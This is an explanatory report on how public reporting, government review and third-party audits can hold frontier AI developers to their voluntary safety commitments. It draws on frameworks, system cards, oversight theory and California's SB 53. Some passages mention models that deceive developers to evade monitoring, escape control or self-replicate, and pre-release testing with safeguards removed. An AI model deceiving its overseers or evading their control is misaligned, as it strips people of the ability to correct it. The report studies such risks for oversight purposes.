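# Public reporting and government review as ways to hold AI developers to their safety promises

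## What AI developers have promised and who can check

Companies that build advanced AI have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to act on what they find. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, meaning that no law required the companies to make them, so it matters who would notice a broken promise and what would happen next. A company can publish its safety policies and test results so that readers can hold it to its promises. Government officials can also test the model or review the company's records themselves. Both already happen to some extent, and people disagree about how much either achieves.

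### The documents, and one promise taken apart

The promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each of these three has published a safety framework, a policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three early frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). All three covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that could copy themselves or automate AI research. In each, the developer promised to check whether a model was nearing a capability threshold, a level of ability that could make a catastrophe possible. If so, it would restrict use of the model and protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run.

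A system card (some companies call it a model card) accompanies the release of a particular model and reports its safety tests and safeguards. The framework sets the general rule, and the card records how the company applied it to that model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate parts on tests for "High" and "Critical" biological capability, two labels that come from the company's framework. It has similar parts for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, followed by a chapter on safeguards.

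The central promise of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is "We won't deploy these very capable models until we've built safeguards" that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. Severe harm here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

In biology, OpenAI's promise addresses the danger that a terrorist with modest training uses a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI tests for this with evaluations, written by specialists, that cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the weapon's release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. It runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker might find a way round refusals. A model crosses the High threshold if it gives a "novice", someone with only a basic technical background,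 meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 already offered. OpenAI has promised to put safeguards against misuse in place before releasing such a model outside the company, and to tighten security around it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* reports that the company applied this rule in July 2025, when it chose to treat that product as High in biology and chemistry and switched on the matching safeguards.

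OpenAI's promise is about as concrete as such promises get, but it still leaves the company a lot of room. Test scores inform the decision about whether a model has reached the threshold, but OpenAI also relies on "holistic judgment". The company gives examples of safeguards but warns readers not to treat them as a checklist. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and that it stays more protective than the other developer. An outsider looking for a breach therefore has to evaluate the company's judgment as well as the test scores, usually with less information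 than the company had.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires it to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI brought in stricter controls and paused the Astra work that did not yet meet them. Readers of the announcement can't tell whether the new controls amounted to a Critical standard, and so can't tell whether this was the halt OpenAI had promised. OpenAI released the model in September. *Safety overview* describes it as the company's first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, with protections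 strengthened to match.

Developers can also rewrite the promise. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework. Anthropic has revised its policy more often. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, included a pledge to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with what GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a substantially updated version, and by July the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Some edits only tidy the wording, but an edit that alters what the developer is committed to do is a material change. Anyone checking a promise therefore has to know which text was in force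 at the time.

### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Companies wrote those frameworks for themselves, but they also made joint promises to governments. In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple followed in July 2024.

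The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies undertook to:

1. test models with internal and external red teams, people who attack a system to find its flaws;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
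6. publish reports on what their models can and can't do;
7. do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. apply AI to problems like cancer and climate change.

The sixth commitment, on public reporting, is fairly specific. Companies would publish a report with every significant public release within scope, covering the safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on societal risks and results of adversarial testing. They would disclose results on dangerous capabilities only as far as was responsible. The second commitment, on governments, is much looser. Companies would join or set up a forum for standards and information and would "engage closely" with governments as appropriate, but officials gained no right to see anything.

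The commitments covered less than the announcements suggested. In the July version, those that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. Read strictly, this meant that a company that always trailed the leader could keep releasing models without ever having to publish a report. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that the September version instead compared new models with the signatory's own most advanced model. They also point out that nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their promises or to tell the public, which seems the larger flaw. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish the evidence (the first adds that the same reports should describe red-teaming procedures).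 For most of the commitments, then, a lack of published evidence is only weak evidence that a company broke its promise, since it might guard its model weights very well and never write about it. Wang and colleagues scored signatories from public documents, so the average of about half marks reflects disclosure at least as much as conduct.

The signatories meant the 2023 commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. Some such regulation is now in force, including California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit those rules, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. So the law now requires some of what developers promise, but the rest is still voluntary.

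The Seoul commitments were announced on 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by the UK and South Korea. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories. Nine had already signed the White House commitments, namely all seven companies from July 2023, plus Cohere and IBM. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. By February 2025, the UK government had added more organisations to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

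Each company's main commitment was to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the full text in AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe how it would keep its models below them. If no safeguard could do that, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories also reaffirmed the practices on the White House list, including public reporting. This extended those practices to companies such as xAI and Mistral, which had never signed the White House commitments.

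On evidence, the Seoul text works in two tiers. Companies promised to be open with the public about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Whatever they held back on those grounds they should still share, in more detail, with trusted parties such as their home governments, again "as appropriate". The company does the sorting. It also promised to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing its risks and its adherence to its own framework. On a literal reading, a company could satisfy that last clause by explaining that no outsider does. (The White House accord of September 2026 belongs with the history of government testing.)

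### Three kinds of checking

Checks on a promise differ in who sees the evidence, who judges it, and who can penalize a company that breaks the promise. Public reporting means publishing safety frameworks, test results and incident reports for anyone to read. In a government review, officials examine a model, a company's records or its premises, whether or not they publish what they find. In a third-party audit, the examiner is neither the developer nor the government.

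| | Who sees the evidence | Who judges it | Who can impose a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | Anyone, but only what the developer publishes | Any reader with the skill and the time | Customers, investors, staff and voters, indirectly; a regulator or court where a law applies |
| Government review | Officials, who may see unpublished material | Officials | The state, where a law gives it the power |
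| Third-party audit | An outside body with access, usually on the developer's terms | That body | Nobody directly; the auditor can only tell those who might |

Government officials who test models by agreement with the developer are in a weaker position than officials who can block a release. The two best-known government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and CAISI tests models under such agreements.

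A recent audit is a successful example of the third kind. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of an OpenAI model before its release. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, got access on 26 October 2026 and sent preliminary findings four days later. With the separate filtering software switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant before the release that refused every such request. With all the production safeguards on, the model had refused throughout. SecureBio sent OpenAI the final report on 13 November, four days before the public release, and published its summary on 2 December, about two weeks after the release.

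SecureBio depended on OpenAI for that access. Under its framework, OpenAI brings in outside evaluators when it judges that a release warrants them and they are "available and feasible". Anthropic has moved some of that choice away from management. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role over the company, can request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports, and the trust must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects.

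The kinds of checking overlap in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by AISI and by Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, so the public can learn about a government's tests from a document the developer publishes.

### From a breach to a penalty

A company faces consequences for breaking a promise only if the breach leaves evidence, someone able to judge that evidence sees it, someone confirms that it was a breach, and someone then imposes the consequences.

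Suppose a developer that had made OpenAI's biology promise released a model above the High threshold with weak safeguards. If the system card had no chapter on safeguards, anyone could spot the gap. But if the developer had run its tests badly and never found out that the model was above the threshold, the card would look in order, and the only evidence would be in internal records or in the memories of staff. Employees at OpenAI are allowed to ask for a summary of test results and report suspected violations. Even when the evidence is published, judging whether a biology evaluation is sound takes someone who knows laboratory work.

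Confirming that a developer broke a promise is probably even harder. The developer can reply that the model, judged holistically, stayed below the threshold, and an outsider who has only the public version can't rerun the tests properly. SecureBio could come closer to doing so because OpenAI had lent it a variant with the biological safeguards removed. The consequence for the developer might be a fine, a lost contract, a resignation or a week of bad press, though bad press may not change anything.

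A breach ends in a penalty only if all four steps succeed. If each step hypothetically succeeds 70% of the time when the earlier ones have, only about a quarter of breaches end in a penalty (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). A big improvement at one step, such as a much longer system card, may therefore barely change the outcome if another step almost never succeeds.

Real figures for these steps would be better, but few exist yet for AI because the steps are so recent. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first policies in late 2023, the Seoul deadline for frameworks fell in early 2025, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Nobody has randomly chosen which developers must publish or which ones get inspected, so researchers can only compare companies that also differ in many other ways. Wang and colleagues found that earlier signatories of the White House commitments tended to score higher.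 Signing may have made those companies more open, or the more open companies may have signed first, and a sample of sixteen is probably too small to tell which.

Other industries have had public reports and inspectors for much longer, and in some of them researchers have run experiments on how well these work. The results apply less directly to AI. An inspector in an older industry usually applies a standard that someone else wrote and that stays the same between visits, while a frontier developer writes its own thresholds and can change them as its models get close to them.

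## How publication and inspection are supposed to enforce a promise

### Police patrols and fire alarms

The usual way of comparing publication with inspection comes from research on how the US Congress controls federal agencies. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two methods. In a "police patrol", Congress looks for breaches on its own initiative. It reads an agency's documents, commissions studies, sends observers and holds hearings, usually covering only a sample of what the agency does. With "fire alarms", Congress makes it easier for citizens and interest groups to look for breaches, for instance by giving them access to information and the right to challenge a decision in court, and steps in when somebody complains.

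McCubbins and Schwartz thought patrols were scarce because legislators were using their time efficiently, not because Congress neglected oversight, as many scholars had believed. Magazinnik summarises the reasoning in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a set of MIT lecture notes: legislators want re-election, so they prefer to look into matters their constituents care about, and alarms shift the work of monitoring on to interest groups. McCubbins and Schwartz also expected alarms to catch more violations, because a patrol misses whatever falls outside its sample, and when a law is vague, officials may not recognise a breach until someone complains about it.

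Whether alarms catch more breaches than official checks depends on the setting, as two invented examples show. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and 100 of them are breaches. Officials who check 500 decisions at random will find about five breaches. If the people affected complain about 60 of the breaches and also send in 140 unfounded complaints, officials will examine 200 cases and find 60 breaches. Here alarms take officials less work and catch far more breaches. Now suppose an industry releases 40 models a year, four of which breach a safety promise, but most of the evidence is in internal records and outsiders notice only one breach. Competent officials who examined all 40 models might find three. That takes much more work than answering one complaint, but it catches three times as many breaches.

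Frontier AI looks more like the second case. There are few developers, and a missing safeguard against biological weapons hurts nobody until someone exploits it, so no injured party complains before then. Outsiders have even less information when a company uses a model only in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that openness about such use would make outside oversight more effective and assure the company's own board and safety staff that it takes the risks seriously.

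The analogy with Congress is imperfect, because Congress can respond to an alarm by passing a law that overrules the agency, while nobody has comparable power over most voluntary commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several kinds of AI governance, finds that developers' voluntary commitments have both the widest gap in capability and the weakest institutional design in its sample. It also notes that California's SB 53 covers reporting and gives the state no authority over deployment.

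The political scientist Rachel Potter has criticised the original theory on other grounds. According to Magazinnik, Potter argues that agencies move first and can set up procedures in their own favour. AI developers write their own frameworks and system cards, so they have at least as much room to do this, and they have a large say in which breaches an outsider could notice.

### Whether to believe a complaint

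An alarm is useful only if the people who hear it have reason to believe it. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, list three ways for a legislator to learn what an agency is doing: look directly, ask the agency, or ask a knowledgeable third party. Looking directly takes time and loses some of the benefit of delegating. The agency knows the most but may not want to share it. A third party spares the legislator the work but may have its own reasons to mislead. Lupia and McCubbins count reports from both the agency and the third party as fire alarms, so in their terms a system card is a fire alarm that the developer operates.

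In one game-theoretic model of the problem, a legislator must choose between an agency's proposal and the existing policy. Each is a point on a line from 0 to 1, and the legislator wants whichever is closer to its own ideal point, but it may not know where the proposal lies. An informant who does know sends a signal, which may be a lie, and the legislator can also pay to find out directly. The informant's motive to lie depends on how far the two want the same outcome and on how much the informant would lose by lying. If the legislator can't learn enough to tell good proposals from bad ones, delegating a decision means giving up control of it, even though the legislator keeps the formal power to reject the result.

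The legislator in this model updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, which also shows how much an informant's motives matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one release in ten breaks a promise. A careful outside researcher complains about 80% of the breaches and 5% of the sound releases. The chance that a complaint from this researcher is justified is then

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64.

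A campaigner who dislikes the company complains about 95% of the breaches but also about 60% of the sound releases. The campaigner misses fewer breaches, but only about 15% of the campaigner's complaints are justified, so an official with little time might reasonably ignore them.

Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, review research on this sort of bias. People who deal with a public office complain when it wrongly refuses them something but keep quiet when it wrongly grants it. In the courts, a dissenting judge can alert a higher court to a bad ruling, but a judge with extreme views may dissent so often that the higher court stops listening. Cameron and Gordon themselves study elections, where challengers have a strong incentive to expose an incumbent's failures. They conclude that these alarms can be very informative, but only if voters can verify them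 with almost no effort, because otherwise the incumbent can dismiss them as fake.

That condition is hard to meet in AI. Few people can confirm that a biology test was too easy, though anyone can see that a system card is missing. Alarms based on published documents should therefore catch missing or late paperwork more reliably than poor testing, which is probably the more dangerous failing.

### Why silence should give a company away

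Economists have argued that companies would publish bad results even if no law required it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, Grossman in an article on warranties and Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*, as one application of a more general theory. A buyer who knows that a salesman could show the test results, and sees that he doesn't, should assume they are bad. The argument is called unravelling because once the firm with the best results publishes them, the others find it harder and harder to withhold theirs.

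For example, three developers might have models with a 1%, a 5% and a 9% chance of causing a serious accident within a year (again, the figures are invented). Each developer knows its own figure. Customers prefer safer models and know the three figures, but they don't know which developer has which. A developer can publish its figure or stay silent, but it can't publish a false one.

1. If all three stay silent, customers treat each as average, at 5%. The developer at 1% is safer than that, so it publishes.
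2. Customers now know that the two silent developers are at 5% and 9%, an average of 7%. The developer at 5% does better by publishing too.
3. One silent developer remains, and customers can work out that its figure is 9%. Silence no longer hides anything.

All companies except the worst disclose, and customers know the truth about the worst anyway. If AI worked this way, a missing test result would hurt a company as much as a terrible one, and there would be little need to require publication.

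The argument needs several assumptions:

- Each developer has run the test, and customers know that it has.
- Customers can verify what a developer publishes.
- Publishing costs the developer nothing.
- Everyone agrees on which results are good news.
- Customers notice silence, draw the right conclusion and act on it.

The argument is much weaker without the first assumption. Suppose there are 60 developers, 20 each at 1%, 5% and 9% risk, and half of each group never ran the test. The 30 untested developers have nothing to publish, and their average risk is 5%. If the ten tested developers at 9% also stay silent, customers face 40 silent developers whose average risk is (30 × 5 + 10 × 9) ÷ 40 = 6%. The tested developers at 1% and 5% still gain by publishing. But those at 9% now pass for 6%, and they will stay silent for as long as customers can't tell them from developers that never ran the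 test. A developer that suspects a bad result also has a reason not to run the test. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes a similar confusion in practice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and in the meantime outsiders could not tell whether it had done any safety testing.

The other assumptions are also doubtful. Outsiders can rarely verify a dangerous-capability score, and publishing the details behind it may help attackers or competitors. It is also unclear which results count as good news. A high score on a hacking test alarms a safety researcher but might attract a customer who wants a strong programming assistant.

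Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the last assumption in a laboratory. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, who then guessed the number. Senders could not lie about the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, so the sender was like a company that wants to look safe. With full unravelling, receivers would guess 1 whenever they saw nothing, and no sender would gain by hiding a higher number.

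In the experiment, senders showed favourable numbers and hid unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen. How much senders hid depended closely on how they expected receivers to act, and on average their expectations were correct. So the senders seem to have knowingly exploited the receivers' credulity.

The receivers fell short in this way when they got no repeated feedback. People who buy AI services probably get even less feedback, because they seldom find out what a missing section of a system card would have contained. But a professional safety researcher may be quicker to suspect the worst than a volunteer in a laboratory game, so the experiment is better evidence about ordinary customers than about the few specialists who follow these documents closely.

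### What has to happen after publication

Even complete and truthful publication changes nothing by itself. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, studied eight American laws that make organisations disclose facts about themselves, on matters such as pollution and nutrition. They describe an "action cycle" with six parts:

1. A law or rule requires disclosure.
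2. The organisation releases new information.
3. Users notice the information and weigh it.
4. Users act differently because of it.
5. The organisation notices the change in their behaviour and weighs it.
6. The organisation changes what it does.

The cycle can stop at any point, or run to the end without achieving its purpose. Fung and colleagues give the example of nutrition labels, which Congress required to reduce heart disease and other chronic illnesses. A label has no effect if shoppers ignore it. If they use it to pick cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, it changes what they buy but doesn't reduce heart disease. Similarly, an AI developer might respond to critics by lengthening its system card without improving its safeguards.

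Users act on information when it helps them get something they already want, reaches them in a usable form when they are making a decision, and makes sense to them. Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles do all of this, since a diner sees a single letter in the window just before going in. Labels on hazardous substances at work have had little impact, partly because workers have few other jobs to choose from. Reports on medical errors have also disappointed. Patients seldom plan a hospital stay and may have little choice of hospital, and most rely on their doctor or their family for advice. (Field experiments on publicity come later.)

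System cards look more like the hospital reports than the restaurant grades. They are long and technical, and they are hard to compare because companies don't all run the same tests. Customers also have less reason to act on them than diners do. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant avoids food poisoning, but a company that avoids a model with weak safeguards against biological weapons does almost nothing to protect itself, because the danger falls on everyone. Even customers who understood the card perfectly might still buy the cheaper or more capable model. Employees, investors worried about lawsuits, journalists and legislators probably have a stronger motive to act. The evidence on readership covers how many of them read the cards.

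The organisation also has to respond. Managers change course when users' reactions threaten something managers care about, and when managers can tell what caused the reactions and act in time. A carmaker may know that a poor rollover rating is hurting sales and still need three or four years to redesign the car. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) argues that the most important condition for success is that users and organisations both build the information into their routine decisions. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) extended the work to eighteen policies and found that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive, because the information is incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it is meant for.

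The prospect of publication sometimes leads organisations to act before anyone has read anything. According to Fung and colleagues, American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures on their releases came out. An AI developer might likewise fix a weakness because it knows the result will be published. That may be partly why OpenAI acted on SecureBio's finding before the release, though nobody outside the company can say. Counting readers could therefore understate the effect of publication.

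### A deterrence calculation

In 1968, the economist Gary Becker set out the standard approach to working out how large a penalty it takes to make a company keep its promise. A company that cares only about money will break a promise if it gains more from doing so than it expects to lose. If the gain is G and the chance of a penalty is p, the penalty has to be at least G ÷ p to deter it.

The probabilities in this table are invented, and each assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Inspection has one fewer step than publication because officials who see internal records can spot and confirm a breach at the same time.

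| Step | Publication | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence comes within reach | 0.5 (published documents contain it) | 0.3 (officials examine the right model or record) |
| Someone competent spots the breach | 0.4 | 0.7 (including confirmation) |
| Someone confirms it | 0.5 | – |
| A penalty follows | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a penalty | 0.02 | 0.105 |

Suppose that skipping a promised safeguard would let a developer release a model earlier and earn an extra 20 million dollars. With publication alone, the total penalty, including fines, lost customers and departing staff, would have to reach 20 million ÷ 0.02, or 1 billion dollars, to deter this. With inspection alone, about 190 million would be enough. If early release were worth 200 million, both figures would be ten times higher.

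Inspection does better here mainly because a penalty is more likely once officials have confirmed a breach, and how likely depends on the law. Suppose officials can test models only by agreement and have no power to fine anyone, and the chance of a penalty after they find a breach therefore drops from 0.5 to 0.05. The overall chance of a penalty falls to 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0105, and the penalty needed rises to about 1.9 billion dollars, nearly twice that for publication. Publication becomes the better option when the chance of a penalty after a confirmed breach is below about 0.095.

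With these numbers, publication has more weak steps than inspection, and improving any one of them would not reverse the ranking. Even if every confirmed breach led to a penalty, publication would reach only 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, just short of inspection's 0.105.

A government can use both. If the two worked independently, the chance that at least one led to a penalty would be 1 − (0.98 × 0.895), or about 0.123, and a penalty of about 163 million dollars would be enough. In practice they would probably affect each other. Inspectors could publish findings that settle arguments outsiders could not, and they could use researchers' complaints to decide where to look. But if companies responded to publication by putting less in writing, inspectors would also have fewer records to examine.

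The calculation leaves out that some companies keep promises because their staff believe in them, and that others may underestimate their chance of getting caught. It also leaves out that no one sets the size of a reputational penalty in advance, so a company may reasonably doubt that it would ever lose a billion dollars.

### Seeing without knowing

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, challenge the idea that people can hold a system to account by looking inside it. They set out ten limits of transparency, several of which apply directly to safety reports. Disclosure achieves little if the people who see a problem have no power to act on it. An organisation can release so much material that the important parts are hard to find. A system can also change after someone has examined it, which makes an accurate description outdated. Their most basic point is that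 seeing a system's parts is different from understanding how it behaves, especially when the behaviour comes from how people and software interact.

Transformer reports that an outside analyst examined the biological tests OpenAI had published for its o1-preview model. The analyst praised OpenAI for sharing them but could not tell from the multiple-choice results whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk, and added, "And I don't know if OpenAI can tell either." A better experiment might have answered the question, but publishing more results of the same kind would not have.

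Still, the example also counts in favour of publication. The analyst could find the weakness in OpenAI's testing only because the company had published the tests, and its own staff might have missed the weakness or preferred not to mention it. Transformer argues for publication mostly on the grounds that outside experts can catch honest mistakes and that society gets time to prepare for dangerous abilities. This may work even if only a few readers understand a biology evaluation, provided that other people trust them and somebody can act on what they find.

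Ananny and Crawford's objection is therefore strongest against publication alone. It also partly applies to inspection, because an official who sees the model weights and every internal email may still not know what a model will do when a determined attacker uses it. But the official, unlike someone who can only read what is published, can ask for another test.

### Capture, and a third party at the table

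A classic objection to inspection is the theory of regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally get the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them. Each firm has a lot at stake and will spend heavily to influence the rules, while the cost to any one member of the public is so small that few people organise against them. Officials may also come to share the industry's views without being bribed, because they hope to work in it later or depend on it for information.

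AI has several features that make capture likely. There are only a few frontier developers, and each could gain or lose a lot of money depending on the rules. Specialists who can evaluate a frontier model are scarce, and developers can usually pay them more than a government can. Where testing is voluntary, officials who embarrass a company risk losing access to its next model. In the deterrence example, capture would reduce the chance that a penalty follows, and it might also make officials less willing to examine the right records. If officials keep their findings confidential, outsiders may never notice the capture.

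In *Tripartism*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite (1991) argued that regulators and firms often do better by cooperating than by fighting over every rule, but that the long, close relationship that makes cooperation possible also makes it easier for firms to capture regulators. Keeping officials at a distance from firms would reduce capture but lose the benefits of cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite instead proposed including a public-interest group that would see all the information the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

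The last right matters because it lets the group act if the regulator becomes too lenient. A firm that wanted to buy leniency would have to win over the group as well as the officials.

The firm might capture the group too, or the group might be so hostile that it wrecks useful cooperation. To prevent capture, Ayres and Braithwaite would let groups compete for the seat, so a group that grows too friendly with the industry can lose it to a rival. They are less reassuring about hostility, though a group with full access to the evidence would at least have less excuse for false alarms than the biased complainants whom Cameron and Gordon describe.

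### When the details are too dangerous to publish

Some safety evidence is dangerous to publish. A report that explained exactly which steps in making a pathogen the model could help with, and how testers got around its refusals, would help researchers check the test, but it would also help anyone planning an attack. The argument for telling officials instead of the public is strongest for this kind of evidence.

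*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes how such reporting could work. Developers would tell government about current and planned training runs, the results of their safety tests, harmful incidents and near misses, and how their safeguards work. The reports on safety tests would include the underlying code and data, so officials could check a result much more easily than a reader of a system card could. Other developers could receive the information on risks and safeguards, but only if they contributed their own. Commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models would go only to government.

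Kolt and colleagues want the officials who receive reports to be able to keep secrets, understand the technical material, and act on it impartially, with adequate resources and legal authority. They accept that governments will need a lot of time and talent to build these abilities. They also suggest that different agencies might receive different reports, with biological findings going to biosecurity specialists, for example. Until a government has these abilities, its officials may fail to act on a confidential report, and no outside reader will have seen it to raise the alarm.

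Independent experts from universities and civil society would also see the information on risks and safeguards, and would advise both government and developers. This comes close to the first of Ayres and Braithwaite's three rights, but the experts would not see everything officials see, and the plan doesn't give them the other two rights. An expert who thought officials were ignoring a serious finding could argue with them but, because of the secrecy, could hardly take the evidence to the public. Several people behind the proposal did the work at Google DeepMind, which may help explain why it covers the protection of commercial information more carefully than what outsiders could do if the government failed to act.

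Developers can combine public reporting with private government review. A company could publish its threshold, the kind of test it ran and its conclusion, and give the laboratory details only to officials. The officials could then state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Readers would still have to trust the officials, but they would know which claim the officials had endorsed and could hold them accountable if it turned out to be wrong.

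## What the laws make public and what only officials see

California and the European Union both divide safety evidence between the public and officials. California's SB 53 relies mostly on publication, while developers in the EU send most of the detail to a regulator and publish much less. Three bills in Congress would go further than SB 53 by having someone other than the developer examine a model.

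### California's SB 53, duty by duty

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. The act, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. OpenAI's framework sets a much higher threshold for severe harm.

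The act wouldn't cover a developer that found a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but it can't change them itself.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from models the company uses internally. The act sets no thresholds and names no tests, so a developer could probably meet the requirement on outside assessment by describing a minimal approach.

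**Changes to the framework.** The developer must review its framework at least once a year. Within 30 days of making a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. The act therefore appears to let a developer weaken a promise, release a model under the weaker version, and explain the change a few weeks later. The developer also makes the initial decision about whether a change is material (studies of unannounced edits are discussed later in this report).

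By the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, any frontier developer must publish some basic facts, such as the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. A system card can serve as this report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results. A large developer that did the same today with a model above the computing threshold would miss the deadline and break the law.

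Developers may black out trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must say what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. An investigator could presumably get the original in a lawsuit, but the act doesn't assign any official to routinely compare the two versions.

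**Risk from internal use.** A developer that uses a model only in-house has not "deployed" it, so it doesn't have to publish a report on it. Instead, the developer must write a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use and send it to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Only OES staff who need the information may see them, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. Lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements late in the bill's passage, according to a California Legislature analysis.

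**Incidents.** A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but OES is required to review only the developers' reports. Individual reports stay confidential, but from January 2027 OES will produce an annual report with anonymised totals.

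The act defines an incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if nobody is injured, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The last category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. If a model broke into another company's computers and nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer in this way. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm. The act does not cover most near misses, which Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to report.

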